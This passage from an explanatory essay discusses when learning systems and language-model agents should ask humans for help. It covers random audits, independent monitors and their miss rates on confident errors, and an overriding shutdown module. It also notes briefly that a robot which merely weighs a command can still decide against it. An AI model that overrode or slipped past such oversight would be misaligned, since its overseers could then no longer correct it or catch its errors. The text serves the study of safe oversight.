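where *L* is a constant. The impossibility result holds even with this second assumption, so the proof needs both.

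The algorithm makes some requests for help at random, which limits the number of mistakes by helping it identify the expert's policy within the class. It also requests help whenever the expert has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits how harmful each mistake can be. Confident errors still happen, but the total risk they add shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

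The assumption about similar situations fits some tasks better than others. A pedestrian stepping into the road may change only a few pixels of the camera image but completely change the right action. Plaut and colleagues point out that similarity can be defined on any description of the situation that satisfies the assumption, not just on images. A program still has to measure the distance, and they suggest using an anomaly detector. But in CoinRun, the anomaly detectors' requests had no correlation with the appearance of the coin. The proof also assumes that the expert's policy never changes, which rules out cases like the cup's new destination.

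The guarantee improves slowly as the run gets longer, especially when describing a situation takes many numbers, as with a camera image, which contains many thousands. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 100,000 requests in a million steps if one number describes the situation, and about 720,000 if it takes ten.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where an action can permanently change what is possible later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no expert and can only act or abstain. If every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile.

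### Can the class be broad enough?

Defenders of these methods reply that a broad enough class of models makes the main assumption harmless. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class containing essentially every world model that a computer could work with. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest a class of all the programs that could describe an expert, giving shorter programs more weight. If the expert's behaviour follows any computable rule, the second class includes that rule.

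In principle, this solves causal confusion. The list would contain both the rule that copies the previous action and the rule that follows the traffic light. These rules disagree when a stopped car faces a green light, so the imitator would probably ask for help there if both were still among the leading models.

The calculation is hard to carry out. If each extra bit of program length halves the initial weight, an expert who takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller. Cohen and colleagues answer that a long period of demonstrations would usually raise this weight, because it nearly doubles at each step where half the models are wrong. The weight rises much more slowly if most wrong models match the expert almost everywhere, as the copying rule does on 99% of the steps in the traffic-light recording.

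Cohen and Hutter say that the method behind their guarantee is intractable, but hope that workable approximations will keep its benefits. Carey is more sceptical, because reasoning about every possible world and set of values is infeasible. Designers would have to use many shortcuts, and each one could introduce the kind of error that the theory excludes.

Learner-gated robots already use such an approximation. A large neural network can represent both the copying rule and the rule that follows the light, so in that sense the class is broad enough. But an ensemble contains only the few networks that training produced, and they may all have learned the copying rule. The proofs require the correct rule to be among the models the gate uses, not just among those the network could have learned.

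Milli and colleagues' results support richer models, since extra features made their robots more obedient. Bobu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a richer model can fit a wrong explanation to almost anything. The results are compatible because extra features help if they include the right one, but can otherwise make it harder to detect that the right one is missing.

### Language-model agents

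Language-model agents face the same decision when they can either continue with a task or ask the user a question. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five, and proposes using reinforcement learning to improve models' judgement of what they can do. The figure comes from models older than today's. Misjudging competence also includes a model underrating itself, and judging a task is different from deciding to ask for help, so the figure is not a miss rate.

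The *HiL-Bench* experiments show that training can improve an agent's choice of questions. But to train or test an agent this way, someone has to know which questions it should have asked. In ordinary use, an agent that wrongly assumes it has understood an instruction leaves no question in the record, just as a confidently mistaken robot leaves no takeover request.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the learner's signal

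A person who can take over at any time, like the teacher in the highway experiment, doesn't need the learner to ask, but has to watch constantly and may react late. Cohen and Hutter add that a person may not recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never act that way themselves. An expert who drives well may therefore still not notice the learner's mistake in time.

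The takeover also has to work when the learner's model is wrong. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that overrides everything else and has code that engineers can verify. A robot that merely takes a command into account can still decide against it.

An independent monitor can replace some human supervision. If a learner makes confident errors on 80 of 10,000 steps and the monitor misses 10% of them, 8 go undetected. But that miss rate has to be measured on confident errors, because the rate for errors in general may be much lower. The progress monitor that accepts an orange marker in place of a red one would miss every error in which the learner makes the same substitution.

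Random audits avoid this dependence because the steps they check don't depend on the learner's signal or the monitor's. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm relies on random requests for much of its guarantee. If each situation were described by a single number, the algorithm would make random requests on about 10% of a million steps. In CoinRun, random requests did better than all five confidence measures.

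If 0.8% of steps are confident errors, as in the opening example, and an expert checks 1% of steps at random, each step has a 0.008 × 0.01 = 0.00008 chance of being a confident error that the expert checks. On average, the expert finds the first confident error after 1/0.00008 = 12,500 steps.

| Share of steps checked | Average steps until the first find | Confident errors by then |
|---|---|---|
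| 0.1% | 125,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 12,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 10 |
| 20% | 625 | 5 |

These figures are averages. With 1% of steps checked, there is a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first 12,500 steps and a 5% chance of finding none in the first 37,400 or so. The figures also assume that the expert recognises every error, and if the expert notices only half of them, the average wait doubles.

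Errors that come in long runs take slightly longer to find but involve fewer incidents. If the 0.8% comes from cars that each sit at a green light for 40 steps, a 1% audit has a 33% chance of catching each incident, because any one of those steps can reveal the problem. The audit catches its first incident after about 15,000 steps on average, by which time about three cars have been stuck.

An audit that finds no confident errors is weak evidence that they are rare, unless the audit is large. To be 95% sure that confident errors affect less than 0.1% of steps, an expert needs to check about 3,000 random steps and find none. If the expert checks 1% of steps, the learner has to run for about 300,000 steps to allow that many checks.

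Whether 12,500 steps is too long depends on how much harm the errors cause. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 21 minutes to complete them. If a typical error means putting a block in the wrong place, 100 errors are acceptable if they reveal a fault that would otherwise continue indefinitely. An agent that makes 100 decisions a day would take four months, which is far too long if the errors are wrong doses of medicine.

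When harm is irreparable, the value of auditing depends on how the audit rate compares with the share of confident errors that are disastrous. If an expert checks 1% of steps before the learner acts, and 1% of confident errors are disastrous, a disaster happens before the expert catches a confident error about half the time. If only 1 in 10,000 is disastrous, this happens about 1% of the time. Catching one error doesn't remove the others, so the risk continues until someone identifies and fixes the cause.

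When a single mistake can't be undone, a designer can make the request depend on the type of action. A robot arm could ask before it lets go of anything fragile, however low its signal. This catches confident errors of that type but also produces many unnecessary requests. It works only if the designer has thought of the type and the robot recognises it. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent because, in a complex environment, nobody can list every bad outcome in advance.
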